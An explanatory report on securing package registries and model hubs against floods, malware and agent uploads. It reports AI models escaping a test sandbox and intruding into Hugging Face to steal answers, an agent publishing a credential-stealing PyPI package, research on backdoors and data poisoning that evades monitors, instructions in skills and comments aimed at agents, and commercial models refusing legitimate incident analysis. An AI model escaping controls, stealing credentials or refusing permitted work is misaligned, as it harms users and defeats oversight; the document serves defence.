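Per-account quotas are more effective when getting an account takes time, money or someone's goodwill. Each way of making accounts harder to get hurts different people.

| Method | What an extra account costs | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Time | Newcomers with something urgent to publish |
| Refundable deposit | Money, and a means of payment | People without a bank card, students, people who publish under a pseudonym |
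| Sponsorship by an established publisher | A sponsor's reputation | People with no contacts in the community |
| Challenge test | A puzzle or some computing time | Disabled people, people with old machines |

Waiting periods work better against stray agents than against planned campaigns. In the PyPI spam campaign, 46 of the accounts had been open for 15 days before the first project appeared. An attacker can also wait out the period on a thousand accounts at once, so using more accounts doesn't lengthen the delay.

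If a registry requires a deposit for each account, the total grows with the number of accounts. At $10 each, 667 accounts would tie up $6,670. An AI company could easily afford that, but an agent that ends up on a registry without being sent there usually has no money to spend. Claude Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number, so a $1 deposit might have stopped it as well as a $100 one, unless it found somebody else's card. The registry would have to handle payments and refunds in many countries, and the payment records would reveal the names of people who had good reason to hide them.

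Sponsorship is harder to fake in bulk if each sponsor can admit only a few newcomers a year and loses that right when one of them floods the registry. It suits a small community better than npm, where most newcomers know nobody who could sponsor them. Challenge tests are the weakest of these methods. Current models can read distorted text and identify objects in pictures, and a puzzle too hard for them will also be too hard for many people. If the test instead makes the applicant's computer do a long calculation, an agent in a data centre will finish it sooner than a student with an old laptop.

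The least harmful arrangement is to keep accounts free but limit how fast newcomers can publish. A newcomer could publish three names a week at no cost, and those who need more could wait, find a sponsor or pay a deposit. Someone in pace's position, with 19 packages left to publish, could then publish them without needing staff to answer an email.

### Closing sign-ups

When limits fail, a registry can refuse all new accounts. RubyGems did this for about 92 hours in May. It gets roughly 40 new users a day, so the closure turned away about 150 people. Most could come back the following week, but a few might have needed an account that day, such as someone taking over a package from a departing maintainer or a student with an assignment due.

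Freezing sign-ups only blocks new accounts. It worked on RubyGems because staff also blocked the accounts that the agents had already opened. On PyPI, the spammers had opened all their accounts before they published anything, so closing sign-ups when the first project appeared would not have stopped them. Freezes also give attackers an easy way to keep newcomers out, since anyone who can flood a registry can make it close sign-ups.

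A registry can reduce the harm by keeping sign-ups open but barring new accounts from publishing until staff lift the block. Newcomers could then set up their login and join a waiting list, and staff could let urgent cases through. Closing sign-ups altogether makes sense when attackers are exploiting a hole in the account system itself, as they were in May.

### The cap at arXiv

arXiv, an open repository where researchers post papers before journal review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month on 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose 4.4% in October to 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

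The increase shows that a cap on each person does not necessarily reduce the total. If most submitters send one or two papers a month, the cap doesn't affect them, and the total keeps growing as more people submit. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, so five people who write together can submit ten papers a month. Extra accounts can get around a cap on a package registry in the same way.

But one month's total can't show that the cap failed. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month, so arXiv could have expected about 41,500 submissions in October without any cap. The actual figure was slightly higher, but October is a day longer than September, and a single month can easily vary by that much. The cap may have held back the most prolific submitters while everyone else sent more. To find out, arXiv would have to compare the number of papers that people above the limit sent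 in September with the number they and their co-authors sent in October.

arXiv is also an imperfect comparison for package registries. Its moderators check papers before they appear, so the cap saves work even if it only spreads submissions out. On most package registries nobody reads the uploads, and a large number of them spread over two weeks can be harder to notice than the same number in a day.

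### Why limits would not have stopped the PyPI package

Claude Mythos 5 published a single package, which any quota that lets new accounts publish would have allowed. A limit of one version a day would have blocked its two updates, but not the first version. According to *categorizing package registries* (2025), a new account's upload to PyPI is available within seconds.

Limits work somewhat better when an attacker takes over a large project. The TanStack attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, and a limit like the one quoted for crates.io, applied to the whole project, would have let through about 36 of them. That is still far too many, because each one could infect other developers. A lower limit would have interfered with TanStack's ordinary work, since a project with dozens of linked packages has good reason to release them together.

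A quota would have kept the PyPI package off the registry only if it had barred the account from publishing anything for at least its first day or two. PyPI could impose this waiting period on every new account, or it could accept uploads immediately and delay making them available to users.

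## Holding and scanning releases before they go live

A delay between upload and installation gives someone time to find malware before it reaches users. The delay can come from an automatic scan, staged publishing that requires a maintainer's approval, or a cooldown on the user's machine. These methods differ in who has to wait and who does the work.

| Delay | Typical length | Who waits | Who does the work |
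|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan | Minutes | Publishers | The registry, whose staff also review alarms |
| Staged publishing | Until someone approves | Publishers | The package's maintainers |
| Cooldown | Three to seven days | Users who set one | Security companies, and users who install early and find problems |

### Staged publishing on npm

npm launched staged publishing in May 2026. A build workflow uploads the finished archive to a queue instead of the public registry. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can then download the archive to inspect it, and approves or rejects it on the website or the command line. Uploading to the queue doesn't require a second factor, but approving does.

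Staged publishing protects a package only if the project also blocks direct releases. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting the trusted workflow to staging, so that npm rejects any direct release from it. If TanStack had been able to do this, the attackers' 84 versions would probably have stayed in the queue, because they controlled the release workflow but apparently no maintainer's second factor.

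The maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one second-factor check. Each batch can include only one version of each package, so a careless maintainer could have released all 84 TanStack versions in two batches. Few maintainers will read a whole archive before approving it, but most would notice a release they hadn't started.

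Staging remains voluntary. According to GitHub, a trusted-publishing setting has allowed staging by default since September, and maintainers have to opt in to direct publishing. Staging also doesn't stop anyone from claiming package names, because when someone stages a new package, npm publishes an empty placeholder under that name before anyone has approved the contents.

### Scanning before release

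In July 2026, npm began scanning new releases before making them available. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, npm then publishes the release, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, or 15 minutes or more at peak times, but npm doesn't guarantee these times. If npm blocks a release, the publisher may get a notice and a chance to appeal.

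Publishers can't withdraw a version during the wait, so someone who realises a minute after uploading that the archive contains a password has to let npm release it before they can withdraw it. For staged releases, npm disables the approval button until the scan finishes.

### Rules for dual-use packages

Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a company's defences or disguising source code, contain code that scanners may flag as malicious. npm (2026) calls these dual-use packages and requires their maintainers to declare them in package.json. Maintainers must also include a DISCLOSURE file that describes the package's capabilities and legitimate use. A declaration may trigger extra scanning and doesn't guarantee publication.

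Maintainers of these packages can publish directly only in an interactive session with a second factor. Every other release has to go through staging, where a maintainer approves it. GitHub's announcement listed trusted publishing among the acceptable methods, but npm's policy allows it only for staging. A project that relied on the announcement alone could have its releases blocked.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* objects that no attacker will file a disclosure, so the paperwork falls on honest security researchers. That is true, but the rule still protects researchers' existing packages, because a thief with a stolen token can't release a new version directly. The article also describes the label as permanent, but npm's policy lets maintainers remove it, though only after a review by npm's staff. A stronger complaint is that maintainers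 can't check whether their package is on npm's list of those that need the label.

### The missing detection figures

npm has not published its scanner's detection method, the share of malware it catches, the share of honest releases it flags or the usual time for an appeal. OpenSourceMalware welcomes scanning before release but points out that npm was already scanning every version when Shai-Hulud spread. If npm has only moved the same scanner to an earlier point, it will catch the same malware sooner and miss the rest as before.

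OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction with GitHub's statement in April that a person confirmed every detection before npm acted. GitHub's reason was that even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware concludes that npm must now block packages automatically, because nobody could do that review in five minutes. That doesn't necessarily follow, since npm could release clean packages after five minutes and hold doubtful ones until a person has reviewed them. npm may also block the most obvious malware automatically, but outsiders can't tell how often.

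npm does not appear to have answered with figures. Its September update explained how scanning works with the staging queue and gave no detection rates.

### How scanners work

Malicious and harmless packages use many of the same functions. A package that starts another program may be compiling code or opening a back door, so a scanner needs other evidence to distinguish the two.

Static rules check the code without running it. Simple rules search for suspicious words, while better ones trace whether the code reads a password and then sends it to an outside address. Other scanners run the package in isolation and record the files it opens and the connections it makes. This can reveal what disguised code does, but malware may stay inactive if it detects the test or is set to start on a certain date. Language models can read the code and judge whether it fits the package's stated purpose. Scanners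 can also use a statistical classifier trained on known malware.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from its counts.

| Tool | Method | Share of malware it caught | Share of harmless packages it flagged | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
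| GuardDog | Static rules that trace data | 90% | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| OSSGadget | Static rules that match text | 92% | 79% | 7.9 |
| Packj, tracing mode | Runs the package in isolation | 95% | 64% | 17.9 |
| SocketAI, rebuilt by the researchers | Language model reads the code alone | 44% | 0.7% | 146 |
| IntelGuard | Language model compares the code with known attacks | 94% | 1.5% | Not reported |

SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the gap between them comes from how each tool used it. SocketAI prompted the model to challenge its own findings, which often led it to drop correct ones. IntelGuard first retrieved similar cases from a collection of more than 8,000 threat reports. GPT-4.1 mini is far behind current models, which might do better with either method.

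These timings weaken OpenSourceMalware's argument that five minutes is too short for a useful test in isolation. Packj took 18 seconds, and even SocketAI finished in under two and a half minutes. Computing power is a bigger constraint. At the speeds in the study, one machine running GuardDog could just about keep up with npm's 30,000 releases a day, while SocketAI would need about 51 in parallel. Five minutes is still too short to catch malware that waits a week before acting, and no scan of a clean first version will find code the attacker adds in the next one.

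The detection rates may also be out of date already. About 80% of the malware in the study made no attempt to evade scanners, which Guo and colleagues attribute to npm not scanning before release, but attackers now have a reason to try. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, and one of them detects abuse of install scripts. npm version 12 no longer runs these scripts by default, so that rule will detect less as attackers move their code elsewhere.

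### Results on live registries

Scanners often do worse on live uploads than on a prepared test set. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) report that their statistical classifier for PyPI caught about 95% of malware in the laboratory but about 69% in a first live trial, with the false-alarm rate set at 1% in both. They then retrained it and ran it on 91,949 packages uploaded over 37 days, 216 of which they identified as malicious. With a 1% limit on false alarms, it caught 180 of these and wrongly flagged 781 harmless packages. Lowering the limit to 0.1% reduced the false alarms to 81, but the classifier then caught only 92 of the malicious packages.

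Two other live trials on PyPI had few false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the false alarms were demonstration packages that people had uploaded as tests. *PyFEX* (2026), which runs the code and has a language model judge the results, flagged 222 packages in 90 days, of which 212 were malicious. Users had already downloaded those 212 packages 91,648 times by the time it found them, which supports scanning before release. Neither result shows what share of all malware the scanner caught. PyFEX, for example, missed some password-guessing tools that PyPI's staff removed.

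PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives, according to Montaruli and colleagues. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites earlier findings that PyPI tools had false-positive rates between 15% and 30%, which left analysts with more than 4,000 false alerts a week. *CHASE* (2026) cites a survey in which people who run package registries named false positives as a major barrier to automatic scanning.

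### Why most alarms can be false

Even a scanner with good detection rates can produce mostly false alarms if malware is rare. A hypothetical registry receives 20,000 releases a day, 20 of them malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

1. Of the 20 malicious releases, the scanner flags 18 and misses 2.
2. Of the 19,980 harmless releases, it flags 1%, or about 200.
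3. Staff therefore receive about 218 alarms, of which 18 are real.

Only about one alarm in twelve is real, so if the registry blocked every flagged release automatically, it would turn away about eleven honest publishers for each attacker. If staff spent a minute checking each alarm first, they would need more than three and a half hours every day. A minute is enough to dismiss an obvious mistake but not to understand an unfamiliar program.

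The result depends heavily on how common malware is, and the published figures for npm differ widely. GitHub says that hundreds of newly published npm packages contain malicious code each day. With 300 malicious releases among 30,000, nearly half of the same scanner's alarms would be real. But Cyber Security News reports that GitHub's advisory database recorded about 18 malicious npm packages a day in the year to May 2026. At that rate, only about one alarm in twenty would be real. The database may leave out much of the malware that npm removes, so the higher figure is probably closer to the true rate.

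A registry can reduce false alarms by acting only when two scanners agree. When Guo and colleagues required both GuardDog and IntelGuard to flag a package, the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.4%, from 1.5% with IntelGuard alone, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 94% to 86%. The registry could block packages that both tools flag and hold those that only one flags. It could also save money by running the cheaper tool on everything and the language model only on packages the cheaper tool flags, although any malware the cheaper tool missed would never reach the model.

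### Scanning without becoming a victim

A scanner that runs packages will eventually run malware, so its owner has to assume every package is hostile. The security company that lost credentials to Claude's PyPI package apparently did not. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, gives three rules for a safer design:

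- Run each package in a new, isolated environment and destroy it afterwards.
- Keep all useful credentials and customer data out of that environment.
- Record every outgoing connection, new process and file access.

Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells monitoring software for this purpose, but the rules don't depend on its product. The second rule matters most because it leaves no credential for malware to steal.

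If a scanner records connections without restricting them, the code it runs can still reach the internet, as it could from RubyDoc.info's container. The scanner should send connections to imitation services where it can, and allow real ones only when analysts need to see what the malware downloads next.

A language model that reads packages needs isolation too, even if it never runs them. An attacker can put instructions for the model in a comment or a description. The model should therefore return a verdict and have no tools that could publish, delete or send anything.

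### Cooldowns and the users who don't wait

Most major package managers now support cooldowns. Willison (2026) lists Bun, Deno, uv, pip and npm among the tools that added or improved them between October 2025 and April 2026. Users often choose a cooldown of seven days. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

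Past attacks suggest that this helps. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight gave the attacker less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents, several of which ended within hours. Datadog Security Labs says the malicious Axios releases were discovered about three hours after publication. These attacks were all eventually found and widely reported, so they may make detection look quicker than it usually is. A seven-day cooldown would not have protected anyone from the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month.

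Few projects turned on Dependabot's cooldown while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, or about 9%, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Many did so because an automated security checker had warned them that they lacked one. GitHub later made a cooldown the default, which has probably protected far more projects than advice did.

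Cal Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people install the release first and get hacked. He adds that a cooldown is easy to bypass by accident, for example by installing a package outside the project where it applies. According to Brockmeier (2026) in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Woodruff replied that cooldown users mostly rely on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly.

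The PyPI incident supports Woodruff, because apparently only security vendors ran that package before PyPI removed it. A cooldown would have protected ordinary users without slowing detection.

If everyone waited a week to install new releases, scanners would still find this kind of malware on the first day. But people found the xz and event-stream attacks by noticing odd behaviour in software they were using. If nobody used a release for a week, such discoveries would start a week later, when everyone installed it at once. Attackers could also write malware that stays harmless until the usual cooldown has passed. A universal cooldown would work better if some users volunteered to install releases early on machines with nothing valuable on them.

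Paterson proposes that the registry impose the wait instead, through an upload queue. Scanners and volunteers could get a new release immediately, and everyone else a few days later. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. The registry could also notify all of a package's maintainers when a release enters the queue, which would reveal many unauthorised releases. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from people who are used to it.

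Both approaches delay security fixes as well as malware. Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown, but if a registry let publishers skip the queue by calling a release urgent, attackers could do the same. Some readers of Brockmeier's article suggested requiring a public vulnerability report for each exemption, but others replied that anyone can file one. A registry could ask someone other than the publisher to confirm the urgency, which would take staff time but only for a small share of releases.

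*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that makes coding agents install the latest release, because agents tend to remember old versions with known flaws from their training data. Without a cooldown, such an agent could install malware minutes after its publication. A safer rule would be to install the newest release that has passed the cooldown, and a more recent one only if it fixes a confirmed vulnerability.

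### Which releases need a person

No large registry has the staff to read every release, so it has to choose which ones to hold. In the hypothetical registry above, suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 daily releases come from new accounts or changed publishers, and these include 15 of the 20 malicious ones. Within that group, the same scanner would raise about 14 true alarms and 10 false ones. Staff could check those 24 alarms carefully, which they couldn't do with the 218 from scanning every release.

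| Release | Suggested hold | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| First releases from a new account | A day, with scanning | Staff, if the scanner raises an alarm |
| New name from an established account | Only if it resembles a popular package or the scanner raises an alarm | Staff |
| First release by a new publisher of a popular package | Until someone approves | Another maintainer, or staff if there is none |
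| Release from a declared agent | Until someone approves | The agent's owner |

A small registry could review more releases by hand. RubyGems gets few enough new users that its staff could perhaps look at each one's first gem, at least when there is no surge in submissions, but npm gets too many for its staff to do the same.

Releases should get the strictest treatment when a package changes publisher, because the package already has users. Someone should have reviewed right9ctrl's first releases of event-stream, although the early ones were harmless and a reviewer might have approved them. npm already imposes a related delay on high-impact accounts. According to GitHub, it makes an account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to object.

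For agent-submitted releases, the agent's owner is a better approver than registry staff. The owner knows whether the agent was supposed to publish anything, and an owner's workload doesn't grow with the number of agents on the registry. Approving a release from a phone is also much faster than waiting days in a staff queue, so owners have less reason to hide an agent. However, owner approval covers only declared agents, just as npm's dual-use rules cover only declared packages. Undeclared agents would face the same holds as any other new account or publisher.

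### Could an agent approve its own release?

An agent with enough of its owner's credentials could probably approve its own staged release. npm describes staged publishing as a way to require "proof-of-presence", meaning that a human authenticates. But npm checks only for a second factor, so an agent that can generate its owner's six-digit codes can approve the release from the command line.

GitHub said in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it would replace these codes with FIDO, the standard behind security keys and passkeys. A physical key that someone has to touch would stop an agent that has only its owner's files and passwords. But the owner could still touch the key because the agent asked, and after fifty routine requests, many people will approve the next one without reading it.

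The owner should therefore approve releases on a device that the agent can't control, such as a phone. The approval page should show what changed since the last version and whether an agent or a person staged the release. For widely used packages, a registry could also require approval from a second maintainer. npm doesn't require this, and it would be impossible for the many packages with only one maintainer.

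Staged publishing doesn't restrain an agent that opened the account itself. Claude Mythos 5 held every credential for its PyPI account, so on a registry with staged publishing it could have staged the malicious package and then approved it. Against such an agent, a registry needs a scan or a hold that the account holder can't waive.

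## Screening models, datasets and agent skills on model hubs

Model hubs can scan uploads much as package registries do, but a scan covers only part of what people upload. Scanners can look for malicious code in a model file. Most of the file, however, consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and these can make a model misbehave without any code. A dataset can cause models trained on it to behave badly. Agent skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task, can misdirect the agent through plain English text.

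### Code inside model files

Many developers share models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects and, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the default for weights in the PyTorch toolkit. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call functions on the machine that loads the file. An attacker can add a call that runs a command of their choice as soon as someone loads the model. The model may then work normally, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

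Some formats other than pickle are also unsafe. Keras, another toolkit, lets developers put their own code into a model through "Lambda layers", which attackers can use in the same way, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as an alternative to pickle, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. A hub could require safetensors for new uploads with little extra work for agents or people, because converting most models takes a few lines of code. Older models are more trouble because somebody has to open the pickle file to convert it, and a hub should do that only on an isolated machine.

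### What Hugging Face's scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, each time someone changes a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this can take a few minutes, and a file without a result may still be waiting for one or may have caused an error. If the scanner finds a file unsafe, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it. The warning helps people who read the model's page, but not programs that download the model automatically. npm, by contrast, holds a release until its scan has finished.

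Cisco has extended ClamAV to detect unsafe code in two common types of model file, .pt and .pkl. Hugging Face also uses Picklescan, which it built with Microsoft, according to JFrog, a security company. The hub lists the functions that each pickle file imports, so a careful user can check for odd ones, such as functions that run system commands, though most users won't know which functions are odd.

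The companies JFrog and Protect AI supply further scans. Code inside weights isn't always malicious, so flagging all of it raises false alarms. Hugging Face says JFrog designed its scanner to reduce these. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* covers a harder problem, attacks that depend on other software libraries. A file may call only a harmless-looking function in a well-known library, and that function then runs the attacker's code. A list of forbidden functions doesn't catch this, so Protect AI's scanner tries to determine what the code would do.

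Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives vulnerabilities in the scanner Picklescan as a reason to use more than one scanner. Protect AI's count of four million scans doesn't show how many malicious models got through, so it can't be compared with the detection rates that Guo and colleagues measured for npm scanners.

Checking the weights also leaves the other files in a repository unchecked. In early May 2026, attackers copied the description of a real OpenAI model, word for word, into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to *Fake OpenAI privacy filter Hugging Face attack*, which draws on research by the security company HiddenLayer, the copy topped the hub's trending list within about 18 hours, with roughly 244,000 downloads. Automated downloads may account for much of that total. The malicious code was in loader.py, a script supplied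 with the model, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped. Hugging Face disabled the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The hub could have caught this copy without analysing any code, because software can easily detect a new account using a famous model's description.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A large model has billions of weights, and nearly all of them contribute a little to every answer. The file contains no readable rule such as "write insecure code when the user mentions this company". Researchers can identify some of the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts, but they can't list everything the model will do. Comparing the file with an earlier version doesn't show whether a change is malicious, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changes the weights whether its purpose is honest or not.

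A hub therefore has to run the model and check its answers, which works poorly for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a test with 500 prompts has about a 61% chance of missing it. The hub would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A backdoor is even harder to detect, because its behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. If the trigger can be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so testers can find it only if they can narrow the search.

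Behavioural tests can catch models that misbehave openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but didn't train them to hide it, and then tried to find them with Anthropic's pre-release audit methods. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and a model trained to hide its behaviour would be a harder test. A hub also couldn't assign a person to every upload. It could reserve full audits for widely used models and give the rest a short automatic test, as long as it publishes the prompts and doesn't label the models "safe".

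### Datasets that look clean

Recent experiments show that reading a dataset, or having an AI model read it, may not reveal what a model trained on it will learn.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude the advantage, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences.

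If a hub publishes each scan result, an agent can upload a dataset, read the result, change a few lines and try again repeatedly. The hub could keep some of its tests private and limit how often an account may resubmit a rejected dataset. It should also assume that attackers have their own copies of any open-source scanner it uses.

Removing the harmful entries from a dataset may not make it safe. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on records of agents at work, some of which contained harmful actions. Models trained on the full records leaked information in 24.9% of tests, compared with 24.6% for models trained on the same records with every harmful action removed. The rate was 15.5% for models trained on records that had been harmless from the start. The researchers think that traces of the harmful intent were spread throughout the records. If a hub finds many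 harmful entries in a dataset, it should therefore reject the whole dataset rather than accept a cleaned version.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can make poisoned data more potent. In one experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

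The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link the German habit to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, so the name becomes the better predictor of the habit. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the lists.

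The same effect appeared with harmful behaviour, but it was weaker. With clean data added, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present and stayed near the untrained model's level under an ordinary prompt. These experiments only fine-tuned small models, so they don't show what would happen when a company trains a large model from scratch. The effect also required clean data that resembled the poisoned data fairly closely, and it didn't appear below a certain number of poisoned examples.

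A hub examines datasets one at a time, but its users combine them, often choosing several for the same task. Testing every combination is impossible, since 100,000 datasets form about five billion pairs. A clean result for a dataset should therefore apply only to that version used alone, and whoever trains the final model has to test it. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing features that mark where data came from, such as unusual templates, before mixing datasets. They haven't tested this, and a hub can't tell in advance which features matter.

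### Agent skills

An agent skill is usually a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as filling in an expense form or deploying a website. The agent follows them with whatever access its user has granted. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* dates the boom in skills to late January 2026, after which daily uploads climbed into the hundreds within weeks. One registry, skills.sh, now lists more than a million skills.

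The number of malicious skills has grown too. ESET, a security company, examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. According to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026), the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000 in the first half of the year, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. That is roughly one blocked skill in every 300 examined. Some of the increase must come from growth in the total number of skills, so these figures don't show that the average skill is now five times as likely to be malicious.

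Conventional scanners often miss malicious skills because the attack may be written in plain language instead of code. For example, a skill can include an instruction to collect the user's access keys and send them to an address. A language model can interpret that instruction but may have difficulty distinguishing a malicious skill from a legitimate backup skill that copies files to a server.

Attackers also change skills after people have come to trust them. Zenity Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. In one campaign on skills.sh, attackers cloned real skills under similar names, waited for installs to accumulate and then added instructions to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs. The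 Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this total counts downloads, not separate victims. Some of those downloads may also have come from people who installed a skill while it was still harmless and never updated it.

A check at first upload would have passed these skills. A marketplace needs to scan every version and compare it with the last one. If an update makes a document-formatting skill read passwords, the marketplace should hold the update until a person has reviewed it. Comparing versions won't catch changes to instructions stored elsewhere. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from skills, identifies a risk in scripts and settings that a skill downloads while running, because their owner can change them without changing the copy on the marketplace. Marketplaces could require each skill to include everything it uses,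 with exceptions for data that has to be current, such as weather forecasts.

Zenity Labs responded by launching a free service that runs skills in a contained environment and monitors what they do. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in this approach, but the approach does address skills that look harmless when read. It helps less with a skill that is harmless until its author changes it.

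So far, marketplaces have mainly responded by removing what researchers report. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users still have to delete the copies on their own machines. Removed skills may also reappear. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads on the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. The marketplace removed it on 3 February, and later that day a Snyk engineer found a renamed copy from the same attacker. Comparing new uploads with removed ones would catch copies with unchanged instructions, but an attacker can have an agent reword the instructions in seconds.

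### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. They had escaped from their test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. OpenAI says the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes their aim as cheating on the test by stealing the answers.

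On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The next day, an agent published a dataset that, when processed, made the hub's servers reveal confidential files, including the hub's own credentials. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

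The malicious dataset did its damage without any user having to download it. A hub opens uploaded files itself, for instance to show a preview. The machines that do this need the same isolation as those that scan packages for malware, with no access to the rest of the hub's network. Hugging Face has since closed the paths that let a dataset run code and tightened the controls on its server clusters.

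The hub's account records identified the wrong people because the agents had used other users' tokens. In May, other OpenAI agents had used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the hub, and one agent then set up a small web proxy there. Anyone who contacted the account owners would have reached people who knew nothing about it. Hubs can reduce this risk by searching public uploads for access tokens they have issued and cancelling any they find.

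Hugging Face also had trouble investigating because commercial AI models refused to analyse its logs of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Other hubs would benefit from having such a model ready before an incident.

### Current rules for automated uploads

Hugging Face's malware scan applies equally to uploads from agents and people, and it works whether or not the uploader names an operator, a base model or the training data. The company expects agents to use the hub, since it provides a command-line tool for them, a server that connects them to the hub and a set of skills. It also supports two-factor authentication, trusted publishing from build workflows and signed changes.

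Owners can describe a model's origin on its page and make users request access before downloading it. These features help careful operators, but they don't restrain an agent that ignores them. Hubs have no common standard for agent-uploaded models, so each has to decide what to require.

### A procedure for agent-uploaded models

Suppose a translation company's agent has fine-tuned an open-weight model for legal documents and wants to publish it. A hub could take the upload through five steps:

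1. **Signed files.** The agent uploads the weights as safetensors, with a signed list of every file's hash. The hub rejects the upload if a file doesn't match, and sends any script that comes with the model for separate review.
2. **Declared origin.** The agent names the exact versions of the base model and the training data. The hub compares the weights with those of the base model.
3. **Declared operator.** The company confirms the upload from an account that the agent can't control, and gives an address where staff can reach a person.
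4. **Limited visibility.** Only the company and the hub's testers can open the model. It stays out of search results and trending lists while the hub scans it and tests its behaviour.
5. **Gated download.** For the first few weeks after testing, users have to request access, and the hub keeps their addresses so that it can warn them if someone finds a problem.

Like a package attestation, the signature doesn't show how the model behaves. But it would have made the tokens in the Hugging Face intrusion less useful, as long as their owners kept their signing keys elsewhere.

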